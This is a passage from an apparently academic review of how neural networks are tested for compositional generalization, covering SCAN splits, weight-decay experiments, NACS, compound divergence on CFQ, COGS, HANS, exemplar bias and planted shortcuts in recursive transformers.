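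Ali's explanation uses a simplified model that can fit the data in two ways. One stores a separate table for each pair of symbols, and the other uses weights that all pairs share. The shared weights learn at a speed proportional to γ², while the tables' learning speed does not depend on γ. Weight decay helps if it shrinks the tables after they have formed but while the shared weights are still learning.

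The model also predicts that very small initial weights can be a disadvantage when training time is limited. With γ = 0.5, the shared weights learn about a fifth as fast as with γ = 1.1. In the experiments, all 12 runs with γ = 1.1 generalised well, but only eight of the 12 with γ = 0.5 got more than half of the held-out cases right. This conflicts with the advice, which Ali attributes to Zhang and colleagues, that smaller initial weights are always better.

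But the model doesn't explain the sudden change near the start of training. It predicts that weight decay helps from about step 200–500 until step 12,000–15,000. Weight decay from step 0 to step 5,000 had no effect, even though it covers at least 4,500 of those steps. Under the update rule Ali gives, the first 100 steps of weight decay shrink a weight by only about 0.12%. It is hard to see how such a small difference could change accuracy by 45 points, so the exact boundary needs independent replication.

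Some of the other results are also unstable. Constant weight decay scored 91.2% in one experiment but 77%, with a standard deviation of 27 points, in another that used the same optimiser. In four-layer transformers, it scored 15%, while weight decay applied in the middle of training scored between 46% and 54%.

### Weight decay on the jump split

Ali then tried four schedules on the jump split, training a two-layer transformer with internal states of 32 numbers for 12,000 steps. He halved the size of these states from 64 because the larger network fitted the training data within 1,500 steps, which left too little time to compare schedules.

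| Weight decay | Complete answers correct | Individual symbols correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 49% |
| First quarter of training | 0% | 57% |
| Middle half of training | 0% | 55% |
| Throughout | 0% | 57% |

None of the networks translated any test command completely correctly at any point in training. Without weight decay, the share of correct symbols peaked at about 60% near step 4,000 and then fell to 49%. Weight decay seems to have limited this decline.

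Ali concludes that transformers of this kind do not reach the compositional solution on the jump split, so changing when weight decay is applied cannot help them find it. The experiment supports this only for one small network, one initialisation scale and four schedules. It doesn't show whether the network was too small to represent the rule or whether training failed to find it.

A difference in the training data could also explain the results. In the reordering task, training shows the symbols in many combinations, so a network that stops memorising pairs has plenty of evidence about how each symbol combines with others, whereas "jump" has no such examples. Ali also followed the common practice of excluding word embeddings from weight decay, so weight decay did not directly penalise the embedding of "jump". Li and colleagues did regularise the word embeddings, and their model's accuracy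 depended heavily on that regularisation. This comparison suggests that what a penalty acts on can matter more than whether it favours small weights, but the networks differed in too many other ways to prove it.

### Whether special architectures build in the answer

A critic could object that the two-stream models succeed because their designers built in the rule the networks were supposed to learn. The jump test is meant to show whether a network will discover that a verb's meaning is independent of what "twice" does to it. Li and colleagues assume this independence from the start and describe their method as a way of using prior knowledge of compositionality. SCAN suits the assumption unusually well, because each action in an answer can be translated from a single word in the command.

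The objection is partly right, but the models still have to learn that "jump" is a verb, what each word means and how "twice" changes the order. The ablations also show that the architecture alone is not enough, since two embeddings without noise or a penalty reached only 14.1%. An ordinary LSTM has an inductive bias too, though a less explicit one.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* goes further and argues that prior knowledge of a task's structure is necessary. That argument depends on the half of the theorem about guarantees. In practice, convolutional networks got most of the jump split right, though their design was not based on SCAN's structure. Ordinary transformers have also learned to generalise this way when trained on data with more verbs or on many small grammars.

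Tasks that fit a built-in assumption less neatly test it more fairly. Li and colleagues made a version of SCAN with adjectives, whose answers must list size, colour and material in a fixed order. Each adjective therefore has both a meaning and a grammatical role, unlike the words in SCAN. One adjective, "rubber", appeared in only one fixed phrase during training. Their model scored 100% on new combinations with "rubber", compared with 2.1% for a standard LSTM.

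They also repeated the English–French test with the invented word "daxy". The model's output matched the expected translation for five of the eight new sentences. The other three used "vous" where the expected translation had "tu", which is also correct. This is good evidence that the method works beyond SCAN, but eight short sentences with one new adjective are a very small sample.

The assumption should cause more trouble when the translation of a word depends on its context. English "bank" can be "banque" or "rive" in French, but the model's primitive embedding for "bank" is the same in every sentence. Russin and colleagues expect the human brain to separate grammar from meaning only partially, with some interaction between the two, but in their experiments, letting context affect word meanings lowered accuracy on the jump split from 78.4% to 42.3%. A model for ordinary language would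 have to let context affect word meanings and still be able to use a word that it has seen in only one context.

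## How test sets are built to expose a wrong rule

A test can expose a wrong rule only if that rule and the intended one give different answers to the test items. A low score can still have other causes, such as an unfamiliar word or a network that never learned the task at all. A valid test therefore has to meet four conditions:

- Every part of the test items occurs in training.
- The candidate rules agree on the training data and disagree on the test items.
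- The same network does well on a random split of the same data, which shows that it can learn the task.
- The experimenters train the network several times from different random starting weights.

The jump split meets all four conditions. Its training set contains "jump" and every function word, and the two rules disagree on every test command. Lake and Baroni trained their best overall network five times, and it was almost perfect on the random split.

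The random split tests whether a network has learned to translate SCAN commands at all. Lake and Baroni's best simple recurrent network without attention got less than 1.5% of the random test commands right and did just as poorly on the training commands. Because it had not learned the task, a near-zero score on the jump split would not have been evidence about how it combines words.

Several runs are necessary because networks with the same design and data can give very different results, as the 25 runs of Syntactic Attention did. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) advise tuning a network's settings on a random split or on part of the training set. Settings tuned on examples that resemble the test set carry information about the test, so the score no longer measures how the network handles combinations it has not seen.

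Even so, a failure on the jump split could come from too little training on one word. Other designs avoid this by withholding a combination of words that are each common in training.

### Familiar words that never occur together

Loula and colleagues built four such splits around the word "right". In each, the network could work out the missing phrase from its parts and from the symmetry between "left" and "right".

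| Phrase missing from training | Related phrases in training | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "walk around right", "jump around left" | 1,173 | 98.43 ± 0.54% |
| any verb with "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "jump right" | 4,476 | 47.62 ± 17.72% |
| any verb directly before "right" | "jump left", "jump around right" | 4,476 | 23.49 ± 8.09% |
| any verb with "around right" | "jump around left", "jump right" | 4,476 | 2.46 ± 2.68% |

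"Turn" follows slightly different rules from the other verbs, since "turn around right" means four turns with no action in between. Loula and colleagues removed commands combining "turn" with the phrase under test from both the training and test sets, and this raised accuracy.

The last three splits have test sets of the same size, so the amount of missing data does not explain why their scores differ. Loula and colleagues suggest that memory plays a part, because "around" repeats its steps four times and "opposite" only twice. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because in the split without "jump right" or "walk right", the network had learned longer phrases such as "jump around right" and still failed on most test commands.

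They then put some of the "around right" commands back into training and tested the network only on "jump around right". Accuracy was almost perfect when training included all of the roughly 1,100 commands for one other verb. It was about 70% with a random 64 of those commands and peaked with 512. The network would have needed none of these examples if it could derive the meaning of "around right" from its parts. The gradual rise suggests that it learned from particular cases instead.

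One verb was enough here, probably because "jump" already shared all its other phrases with the remaining verbs, so the network could treat them alike. In the jump split, even three verbs in every construction are not enough. That split therefore shows that a network does not extend known phrases to an isolated verb, while the "around right" split shows that it does not build a new phrase from known modifiers.

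### Longer answers than any in training

Lake and Baroni's length split divides commands by the length of their answers. The training set has all 16,990 commands with answers of up to 22 actions, and the test set has the other 3,920, with answers of 24 to 48 actions. A rule that no answer exceeds 22 actions fits every training command but fails on every test command.

The best of the 180 architectures on this test, a small GRU with attention, scored 20.8%, while the overall-best network scored 13.8%. Nearly all of the overall-best network's correct answers were among the shortest in the test set, and its accuracy fell sharply between 25 and 26 actions. It succeeded only on some commands of eight or nine words, and commands of those lengths also have the longest answers in training.

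Lake and Baroni tested whether the networks failed only because they ended their answers too soon. They made the decoder continue until each answer reached the correct length. Accuracy rose to 23.6% for the overall-best network and to 60.2% for the GRU. A network that had learned everything except when to stop would have scored close to 100%. Stopping too early explains a large part of the GRU's failure but only a small part of the other network's. Even with the correct length, the GRU's accuracy fell from 95.76% on answers of 24 actions to 22.8% on answers of 48.

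The length split is hard to interpret because it changes several things at once. Longer answers require more counting and memory, and they come from combinations of phrases that are rare or absent in training. For example, no training command joins an "around … twice" phrase to an "opposite … thrice" phrase.

### SCAN in reverse

A high score also needs checking, because a network can do well on SCAN without learning a method that would work on other tasks. Bastings and colleagues swapped the input and output of every SCAN example to make a task called NACS, in which the network receives the actions and must write a command.

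Several commands can be correct for the same actions. Four left turns in a row could be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and WALK RUN could be "walk and run" or "run after walk". Bastings and colleagues accepted any command that translates back into the given actions. Unlike in SCAN, the network has to keep track of the words it has already produced. If it begins its answer to WALK RUN with "walk", the next word must be "and", and if it begins with "run", the next word must be "after".

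Bastings and colleagues ran their networks with attention on NACS, including the versions whose decoders do not receive the previous output symbol. All the networks in the table scored 100% on SCAN's random split. The last column gives the scores after the researchers added 32 composed "jump" commands to the training data, which brought all these networks to at least 99.6% on SCAN.

| Network | NACS, random | NACS, turn-left | NACS, jump | NACS, jump with 32 examples |
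|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 99.8% | 44.1% | 0.3% | 69.1% |
| Simple recurrent, previous output removed | 61.1% | 18.6% | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| GRU | 99.8% | 55.9% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| GRU, previous output removed | 51.2% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 10.9% |

On SCAN's turn-left split, removing the previous output greatly improved the GRU, but on NACS, which reverses the task, the same change lowered its score from 55.9% to 16.9%. Someone choosing a network by its SCAN score would therefore have picked a decoder that does badly on NACS.

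The networks without previous output fail the random-split check on NACS, so their low scores on the other splits are weak evidence about composition. The two complete networks pass the check with 99.8%, so their near-zero scores on the jump split are good evidence that the failure also occurs when the network has to write the word "jump" instead of reading it.

Bastings and colleagues consider NACS closer to real uses such as translation. In their English–French experiment, the GRU scored 32.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and 30.2 without the previous output. Removing the previous output also lowered the score on NACS, but by much more.

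### Measuring how new the combinations are

For each split described so far, the experimenters chose by hand what to withhold. Keysers and colleagues wanted a general measure of how well a split tests composition. They call the basic elements of a data set atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. They consider a test set good if its distribution of atoms is nearly the same as the training set's and its distribution of compounds is as different as possible.

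The measure applies to data that a program generates from a set of rules. The atoms are the rules, and the compounds are groups of linked rule applications. Let *p*ₖ be the share of item *k* in the training set *V* and *q*ₖ its share in the test set *W*. The two divergences are

*D*_A(*V* ‖ *W*) = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ^0.5 *q*ₖ^0.5 for atoms

*D*_C(*V* ‖ *W*) = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ^0.1 *q*ₖ^0.9 for compounds

Both are 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Small compounds often occur inside larger ones, so Keysers and colleagues weight each compound to avoid counting the same material twice. A compound that always occurs within the same larger compound gets a weight of zero.

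A language of four commands is enough to show how the formulas work. Its atoms are the words "walk", "jump", "twice" and "thrice", its compounds are the four commands, and every set contains 20 examples.

| | walk twice | jump thrice | walk thrice | jump twice | *D*_A | *D*_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split: training | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Even split: test | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | | |
| Complete separation: training | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
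| Complete separation: test | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | | |
| Slight overlap: training | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Slight overlap: test | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | | |

In all three splits, each word makes up a quarter of the words on both sides, so the atom divergence is 0. For the slight overlap, the compound shares are 0.45 and 0.05, and the sum is

2 × 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9 + 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9 = 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847

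which gives a compound divergence of 0.15. With an exponent of 0.5, as for atoms, it would be 0.40. Keysers and colleagues chose the unequal exponents because it matters more whether a compound occurs in training at all than whether it is equally common on both sides. One example of "jump twice" among 20 gives the network a chance to learn it.

Their algorithm builds a split by starting with two empty sets and adding one example at a time, choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes examples to escape a poor start. A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split has the highest compound divergence the algorithm can reach with an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

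By this standard, the jump split changes the atom distribution too much. With words as atoms, the atom divergence is about 0.09 for its distinct commands and still about 0.05 when the extra copies of "jump" are counted. Keysers and colleagues, who used rules as atoms, found that experiments with very different atom distributions generally have lower accuracy than their compound divergence would predict. Part of the failure on "jump" may therefore come from the rarity of the word rather than the new combinations.

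Keysers and colleagues applied the method to SCAN and to their own data set, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). CFQ has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, and a network has to translate each into a database query. Its generator uses 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN. The researchers trained each network five times per split. The Universal Transformer in the table is a Transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly.

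| Data and split | Compound divergence | LSTM with attention | Transformer | Universal Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random | 0.05 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SCAN, MCD | 0.73–0.74 | 6.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| CFQ, random | 0.00 | 97.4% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| CFQ, MCD | 0.69–0.71 | 14.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |

Other splits had intermediate compound divergences. On SCAN, accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a compound divergence of about 0.2 and then fell. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for 11–22%. Length is thus a poor explanation for most of the failures, although accuracy on the split by answer length was lower than its compound divergence predicted.

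*-CFQ* (2020) cites work that found the same relation between divergence and accuracy in networks designed for composition, including the one by Li and colleagues that nearly solved the jump split. A design that solves the problem of one isolated verb may still do poorly when many kinds of combination are new.

The MCD splits of SCAN also pass the check on parts, since Shaw and colleagues showed that the training commands use every rule the test requires. But these splits come with no clear statement of what is missing from training. An algorithm chose the test items, and CFQ questions sampled from the two sides of an MCD split look much alike. An experimenter can measure how strongly a network depends on familiar combinations, but can't easily write down a wrong rule that predicts the failures.

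### New words and new structures in English sentences

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) defines every gap between its training and test sentences in linguistic terms. In its logical formulas, "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), where x₁ is the cat, x₂ is the event of smiling, and the numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from 0.

The training set has 24,155 examples, and the test covers 21 kinds of gap with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure but the two never appeared together in training. The other three are structural, meaning that the sentence pattern itself is new. The table gives accuracy for some of the lexical cases and all three structural ones, averaged over five runs.

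| Training example | Test example | Transformer | LSTM reading both ways | LSTM reading one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry liked a cockroach | The cockroach ate the bat | 87% | 28% | 51% |
| The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed | 99% | 45% | 48% |
| shark (alone) | A shark examined the child | 17% | 2% | 3% |
| shark (alone) | A chief heard the shark | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned | 0% | 0% | 0% |
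| Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor | 0% | 0% | 2% |

All three networks scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences. They averaged 35%, 16% and 32% across the 21 gaps, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points between runs. A larger transformer averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 26 points, so a single run would have been a poor guide to its average.

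The isolated noun "shark" is the closest counterpart to "jump", and its scores are among the lowest of the lexical cases. When Kim and Linzen provided 100 examples for each lexical case instead of one, the transformer's accuracy on isolated common nouns rose to more than 80%. Its average over all the lexical cases rose from about 41% to about 74%, but its scores on the structural cases stayed at zero. More experience with a word evidently helps a network use that word in a new position, but doesn't help it build a new sentence pattern.

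An average over all 21 gaps hides this difference. Since 18 of them are lexical, a model could get 86% without translating any new structure correctly. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical part of COGS as learning to fill fixed templates. It treats proper nouns in object position separately, because networks do worse on them than on other lexical cases. Kim and Linzen had already found that the transformer got 87% when a common noun moved from object to subject but only 45% when a proper noun did, although the formula for a proper noun is simpler.

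The scores of zero on structure are hard to interpret because deeply nested sentences have long formulas, with position numbers that the network may never have written. Kim and Linzen checked whether these numbers were the obstacle. Only 0.5% of the errors on deeper nesting had the right structure with wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the network ended its answer too early. When they looked only at three to five levels of nesting, which people can understand, the networks still scored 3% or less.

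*ReCOGS* (2023) raises the broader objection that a network may interpret a sentence correctly but fail to express its meaning in the exact notation that COGS requires. The paper identifies three incidental details of the notation that strongly affect accuracy, and argues that they cast doubt on COGS as a test of meaning. The random-split check only partly addresses this objection, because it shows that a network can write the notation for familiar structures but not that it can do so for longer or rearranged ones.

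Kim and Linzen doubt that one of the gaps in their training sentences also exists in the language people learn from. Their training sentences never attach a phrase such as "on the plate" to a subject. In a sample of speech to children, they found 13 subjects with such a phrase in statements, compared with more than 100 objects, and also many fragments such as "a disk from a game". Children therefore hear some evidence for the structure, and it is not known whether people would generalise to it without any.

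### When a held-out combination is a fair test

A test combination can be absent from training and still require nothing new from the network. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences of functions on strings of letters, such as sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels. Two sequences are composition-equivalent if they give the same output for every input under consideration. For example, keeping the vowels and then sorting them gives the same result as sorting first. If one order is in training and the other is in the test, a network can succeed by treating the test sequence as the equivalent one from training.

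To remove such pairs, Pruthi and colleagues used six functions that each replace every letter with another according to a random table, so different sequences of these functions almost never do the same thing. They trained small transformers on 80% of the sequences of a given length and tested them on the rest. "Direct" models learned to write only the final output, while "step-by-step" models also wrote the result of each function.

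The direct models got 0% of the new sequences right at every length from two to six functions, although they had learned the training sequences perfectly and could apply them to new strings. The step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the same split. When Pruthi and colleagues padded the sequences with a function that does nothing, the direct models also became nearly perfect. The padding creates pairs of equivalent sequences, because moving the do-nothing function to another position doesn't change the output.

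The next experiment varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. It used sequences of six string functions, such as sorting, joining and picking the most frequent letter.

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of the direct model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

The result depends on a low threshold for equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of 1,000 random inputs. When they required a match on 95%, many partial equivalents counted as different, and the direct model scored 84% on a split that supposedly had no equivalents. A benchmark can therefore look free of shortcuts but contain enough of them to produce a high score.

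Some test commands in the turn-left split have the same answers as training commands, but none in the jump split do.

Pruthi and colleagues also measured module coverage, meaning how similarly training and test use each function in each position and next to each other function. For a sequence of *k* functions, the shift in positions is

*D*_pos = (1/*k*) Σⱼ Σᵢ *q*ᵢⱼ log(*q*ᵢⱼ / *p*ᵢⱼ)

where *p*ᵢⱼ and *q*ᵢⱼ are the shares of training and test sequences that have function *i* in position *j*. Suppose only two functions can fill a position. If each fills it half the time in training, but one fills it 90% of the time in the test, that position contributes 0.37. If the same function fills it only 10% of the time in training, the contribution is 1.76. A similar formula compares neighbouring pairs.

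Accuracy fell steadily as the shift in positions grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. The step-by-step models also did well only near the sequence length they had trained on. Changing the length moved the functions and the empty steps to unfamiliar positions, so models may fail on longer sequences partly because their training did not cover those positions. The same could apply to SCAN's length split, though Pruthi and colleagues did not test it.

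In the jump split, the pair "jump twice" never appears in training, so the divergence for pairs is infinite. The same holds for "around right" in the split that withholds it. A test with such a gap is still fair, because its purpose is to find out whether the network can fill the gap. But the conclusion is limited, because a network that fails may still be able to recombine parts that appeared in varied combinations during training. The direct models' 0% is a more general failure, because they could not carry out new sequences even though their training sequences had no systematic gap in positions or neighbours.

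Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect of equivalence when they had Llama 3-8B, a pretrained language model, predict the output of short programs from a coding benchmark. Further training raised accuracy substantially when it included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and only slightly when it didn't. They could not control the length or structure of these programs, so equivalence may not be the only cause.

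### What an accuracy score leaves open

Even a fair test measures only how often a network is wrong, so different wrong rules can get the same score. On the jump split, a network that always treats "jump" as "walk" in longer commands scores 0%, and so does one that always writes JUMP once and stops. In the "around right" test, the network of Loula and colleagues translated "jump right after walk around right" correctly but wrote one left turn among the four right turns for "walk around right" alone. Many rules could produce its accuracy of 2.46%, and its answers do not obviously follow any of them.

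The network with the lower score can also make more systematic errors. On the COGS sentences that turn an active verb into a passive one, the transformer made only 49 errors in five runs, but 39 of them had the wrong structure. The unidirectional LSTM made 2,591 errors, and only seven had the wrong structure. It typically wrote a formula that was correct except for one element, such as "inflate" in place of "bless".

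## How to find out which wrong rule a network has learned

When two wrong rules give the same accuracy, an experimenter can often tell which one a network has learned from its wrong answers. The experimenter lists the candidate rules, works out the output each would produce for a test command, and compares these with the network's output. For example, four candidate rules produce four different outputs for "jump left twice".

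| Candidate rule | Answer to "jump left twice" |
|---|---|
| Compositional rule | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| Treat "jump" as a familiar verb, such as "walk" | LTURN WALK LTURN WALK |
| Read "jump" as a one-word command and ignore the rest | JUMP |
| Copy the answer to a similar training command, such as "turn left twice" | LTURN LTURN |

The wrong rule that Li and colleagues described excludes the first and third answers, which contain JUMP, but allows both of the others.

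Researchers can test the copying hypothesis only if they specify which command's answer the network copies. The training set contains every sentence pattern with "walk", so a network that treats "jump" as "walk" always produces an answer that also occurs in training. The repeats of training answers that Jiang and colleagues found therefore fit both substitution and copying.

### Counting matches

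A rule's match rate is the share of test commands on which the network's whole output equals the rule's prediction. Only commands on which candidate rules make different predictions can distinguish them. The two composed "jump" commands that Lake and Baroni's median network got right both began with "jump and". A simple rule that writes JUMP for the opening word and then translates the rest would give the same answers as the compositional rule on both commands. But it would also have got right the other 79 commands beginning with "jump and", all of which the network got wrong.

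A match is stronger evidence when it is unlikely to happen by chance. Four actions chosen at random from six would match a given answer once in 1,296 tries, while a random yes-or-no answer is right half the time. Since networks don't choose actions at random, it is fairer to compare a rule's match rate with those of other plausible rules. The comparison should account for how many answers each rule allows. "Treat 'jump' as any one familiar verb" allows three answers to "jump left twice", so it will match more often than "treat 'jump' as 'walk'", even if it explains the network no better.

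Kharitonov and Chaabouni counted training runs instead of single answers, which reveals differences between runs that an average accuracy would hide. A run counted towards a rule only if it agreed with that rule perfectly. In one task, the entire training set was a single example in which a number of *a*'s produced twice as many *b*'s. If the example has 5 *a*'s and 10 *b*'s and the test input has 6 *a*'s, a network that memorised the answer writes 10 *b*'s, one that learned to add five writes 11, and one that learned to double writes 12. The convolutional networks and transformers always memorised. As the training example grew longer, a considerable share of the LSTM runs switched to doubling.

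### Checking for search errors

A wrong output is evidence about the network's rule only if the network actually prefers it to the correct answer. Because the decoder picks one symbol at a time, it can miss a more probable answer, as in this invented example for "jump twice":

| Answer | First action | Second action | End marker | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALK WALK | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
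| JUMP JUMP | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

The decoder starts with WALK because 0.55 is larger than 0.45, and produces the less probable answer. Counting this output as a match for substitution would be a mistake.

To check for such errors, the experimenter runs the decoder again on the correct answer, supplying the correct earlier symbols at each step, and adds up the log probabilities of the answer's symbols. This sum is the loss for that answer with the sign reversed. The experimenter then computes the same sum for the network's own output. The search failed if the correct answer has the higher sum, whereas a higher sum for the network's output means the error comes from what the network learned. On the length split, Lake and Baroni could attribute fewer than one error per run to the search, out of thousands of test commands. They reached the same conclusion for the jump split.

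This check compares only two sequences, and a third could be more probable than either. To identify the rule, an experimenter can score every candidate rule's answer in the same way, which also shows how close the other candidates came.

### Separating rules from similarity

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapts a method from cognitive psychology to test whether a system generalizes from rules or from exemplars. A rule-based learner uses the fewest features that separate the categories, while an exemplar-based learner relies on overall similarity to the examples it has seen, so it also uses features that aren't needed to tell the categories apart.

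In one illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner sees one of three training sets and then must name a green circle.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond = dax, purple circle = fep | either answer | either answer |
| Zero-shot | green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep | dax | dax |
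| Partial exposure | green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep, purple circle = fep | dax | undecided |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the name the learner gives the green circle shows which feature it picks up more easily. In partial exposure, the purple diamond and the purple circle have the same name, so a rule-based learner can infer that shape is irrelevant. To an exemplar-based learner, the green circle still resembles a dax in colour and a fep in shape.

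Two numbers summarise the results, both based on accuracy for the held-out combination:

- feature-level bias = accuracy after cue conflict − 0.5
- exemplar bias = accuracy after zero-shot training − accuracy after partial exposure

The zero-shot condition is a baseline that shows whether the learner has picked up the relevant feature at all and can handle a new value of the irrelevant one.

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the measure on learners whose behaviour they knew. A linear classifier, which can only learn a simple boundary, had no exemplar bias. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to training points, had a large one. Neural networks fell in between, and wider networks had a larger bias than narrower ones.

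They then trained a small LSTM to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which appears in about half of all reviews and equally often in both kinds. The network got 84% of the held-out reviews right when no training review contained "film", but only 30.1% after partial exposure, in which every training review with "film" had the opposite sentiment from the test reviews. The exemplar bias was therefore 0.54. After cue conflict, accuracy was 19.7%, so "film" was also easier for the network to learn than sentiment.

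The extra training examples made the network worse, and the same happened with photographs of faces. A network trained to classify people as male or not, using data with no blond men, was 60.2% accurate on blond men. Its accuracy on them rose to 75.1% when Dasgupta and colleagues also removed all other blond people from the data.

They argue that this effect isn't just sensitivity to a correlation between the irrelevant feature and the category, because accuracy stayed close to the zero-shot level when they trained on other data with the same correlation, 0.58. But their formula implies that any other balanced training set with that correlation has to include some examples of the test combination, which makes better accuracy unsurprising. The comparison therefore supports their argument less strongly than it seems to.

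### The jump split as partial exposure

Dasgupta and colleagues liken partial exposure to Lake and Baroni's test. The two match exactly when the only question about each command is whether its answer contains JUMP. The relevant feature is then whether the command contains the word "jump", and the irrelevant feature is whether it has more than one word.

| | One word | More than one word |
|---|---|---|
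| Without "jump" | "walk": no JUMP | "walk twice": no JUMP |
| With "jump" | "jump": JUMP | "jump twice": held out |

Training covers three of the four cells, and "walk" corresponds to the purple diamond. The answers to "walk" and "walk twice" both lack JUMP, so length is irrelevant, and a rule-based learner would include JUMP in its answer to "jump twice". The wrong rule depends on both features, because it allows JUMP only if the command is "jump" alone. For an exemplar-based learner, the evidence conflicts, since "jump twice" shares a word with "jump" but is longer, like thousands of commands whose answers lack JUMP.

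A low score on the jump split doesn't measure exemplar bias, because the split has no zero-shot baseline. Dasgupta and colleagues did not run their tests on SCAN, but researchers could make a baseline by training a network only on one-word commands and checking whether its answer to "jump twice" contains JUMP. This check ignores the structure of the answer, so a network that wrongly answers "jump twice" with a single JUMP would still count as rule-based.

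### Writing a test from named shortcuts

Researchers can turn suspected shortcuts into test items, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did with the HANS test set in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. They suspected that models used three shortcut rules.

| Shortcut | What it assumes | Pair on which it fails |
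|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise implies any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A premise implies any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise implies any complete phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

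The usual training set, MNLI, favors these shortcuts. It has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could keep the shortcut and learn a separate rule about negation to handle them.

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. To avoid other sources of difficulty, they chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly and used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

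"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was state of the art at the time. All four did well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were nearly always right on the half where the shortcuts give the correct answer, but mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models were following a systematic rule and were not just confused. By contrast, 95 people recruited online scored about the same on both halves, 75% and 77%.

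The test is less good at showing which of the three shortcuts a model uses. Any unbroken string of words from the premise also consists of the premise's words, so the lexical overlap rule alone predicts failure on all three parts. One of the four models ignores word order altogether, so this rule must explain its failures. BERT fits none of the rules exactly. It correctly rejected 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% of pairs that swapped subject and object.

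### Planting a shortcut

With HANS, researchers have to guess what a model has learned from existing data. They can avoid guessing by putting a known shortcut into the training data. Yang, Li and colleagues did this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), using small transformers that evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step and keep only the last digit of each result.

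A full-trace model writes all its steps in one sequence and can read everything it has written. A recursive model starts a fresh context for each subproblem and passes back only the result. When the two were tested on traces 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the full-trace model's accuracy was 14.2% and the recursive model's was 99.6%. This gap is not enough to identify which rule the full-trace model had learned.

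In one of Yang and colleagues' planted designs, the model evaluates an inner expression with value *z*, squares that value twice and adds a number *Y*. In training, *Y* is always the digit that makes the final answer equal to *z*. If *z* is 3, then *z*⁴ is 81, whose last digit is 1, and *Y* is 2. The answer is 1 + 2 = 3, which a model can also get by copying the 3 from earlier in the trace. At test time, the researchers draw a new *Y*. If it is 7, the right answer is 8, but a model that copies still writes 3.

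The recursive model can't use this shortcut, because its context for the final addition contains only the 1 and *Y*. The 1 doesn't determine *z*, since the fourth powers of 1, 3, 7 and 9 all end in 1.

The shortcut rate is the share of test expressions on which the model's answer equals the one the shortcut gives:

shortcut rate = (1/*N*) Σₓ **1**[answer(*x*) = *S*(*x*)]

where *S*(*x*) is the planted signal, *N* is the number of test expressions, and **1** counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues used 300 test expressions for each of six designs.

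| Planted signal | Full-trace accuracy | Shortcut rate | Recursive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an inner expression | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Hidden intermediate number | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three inner results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three inner results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Sum of the positions of inner results equal to 0 | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
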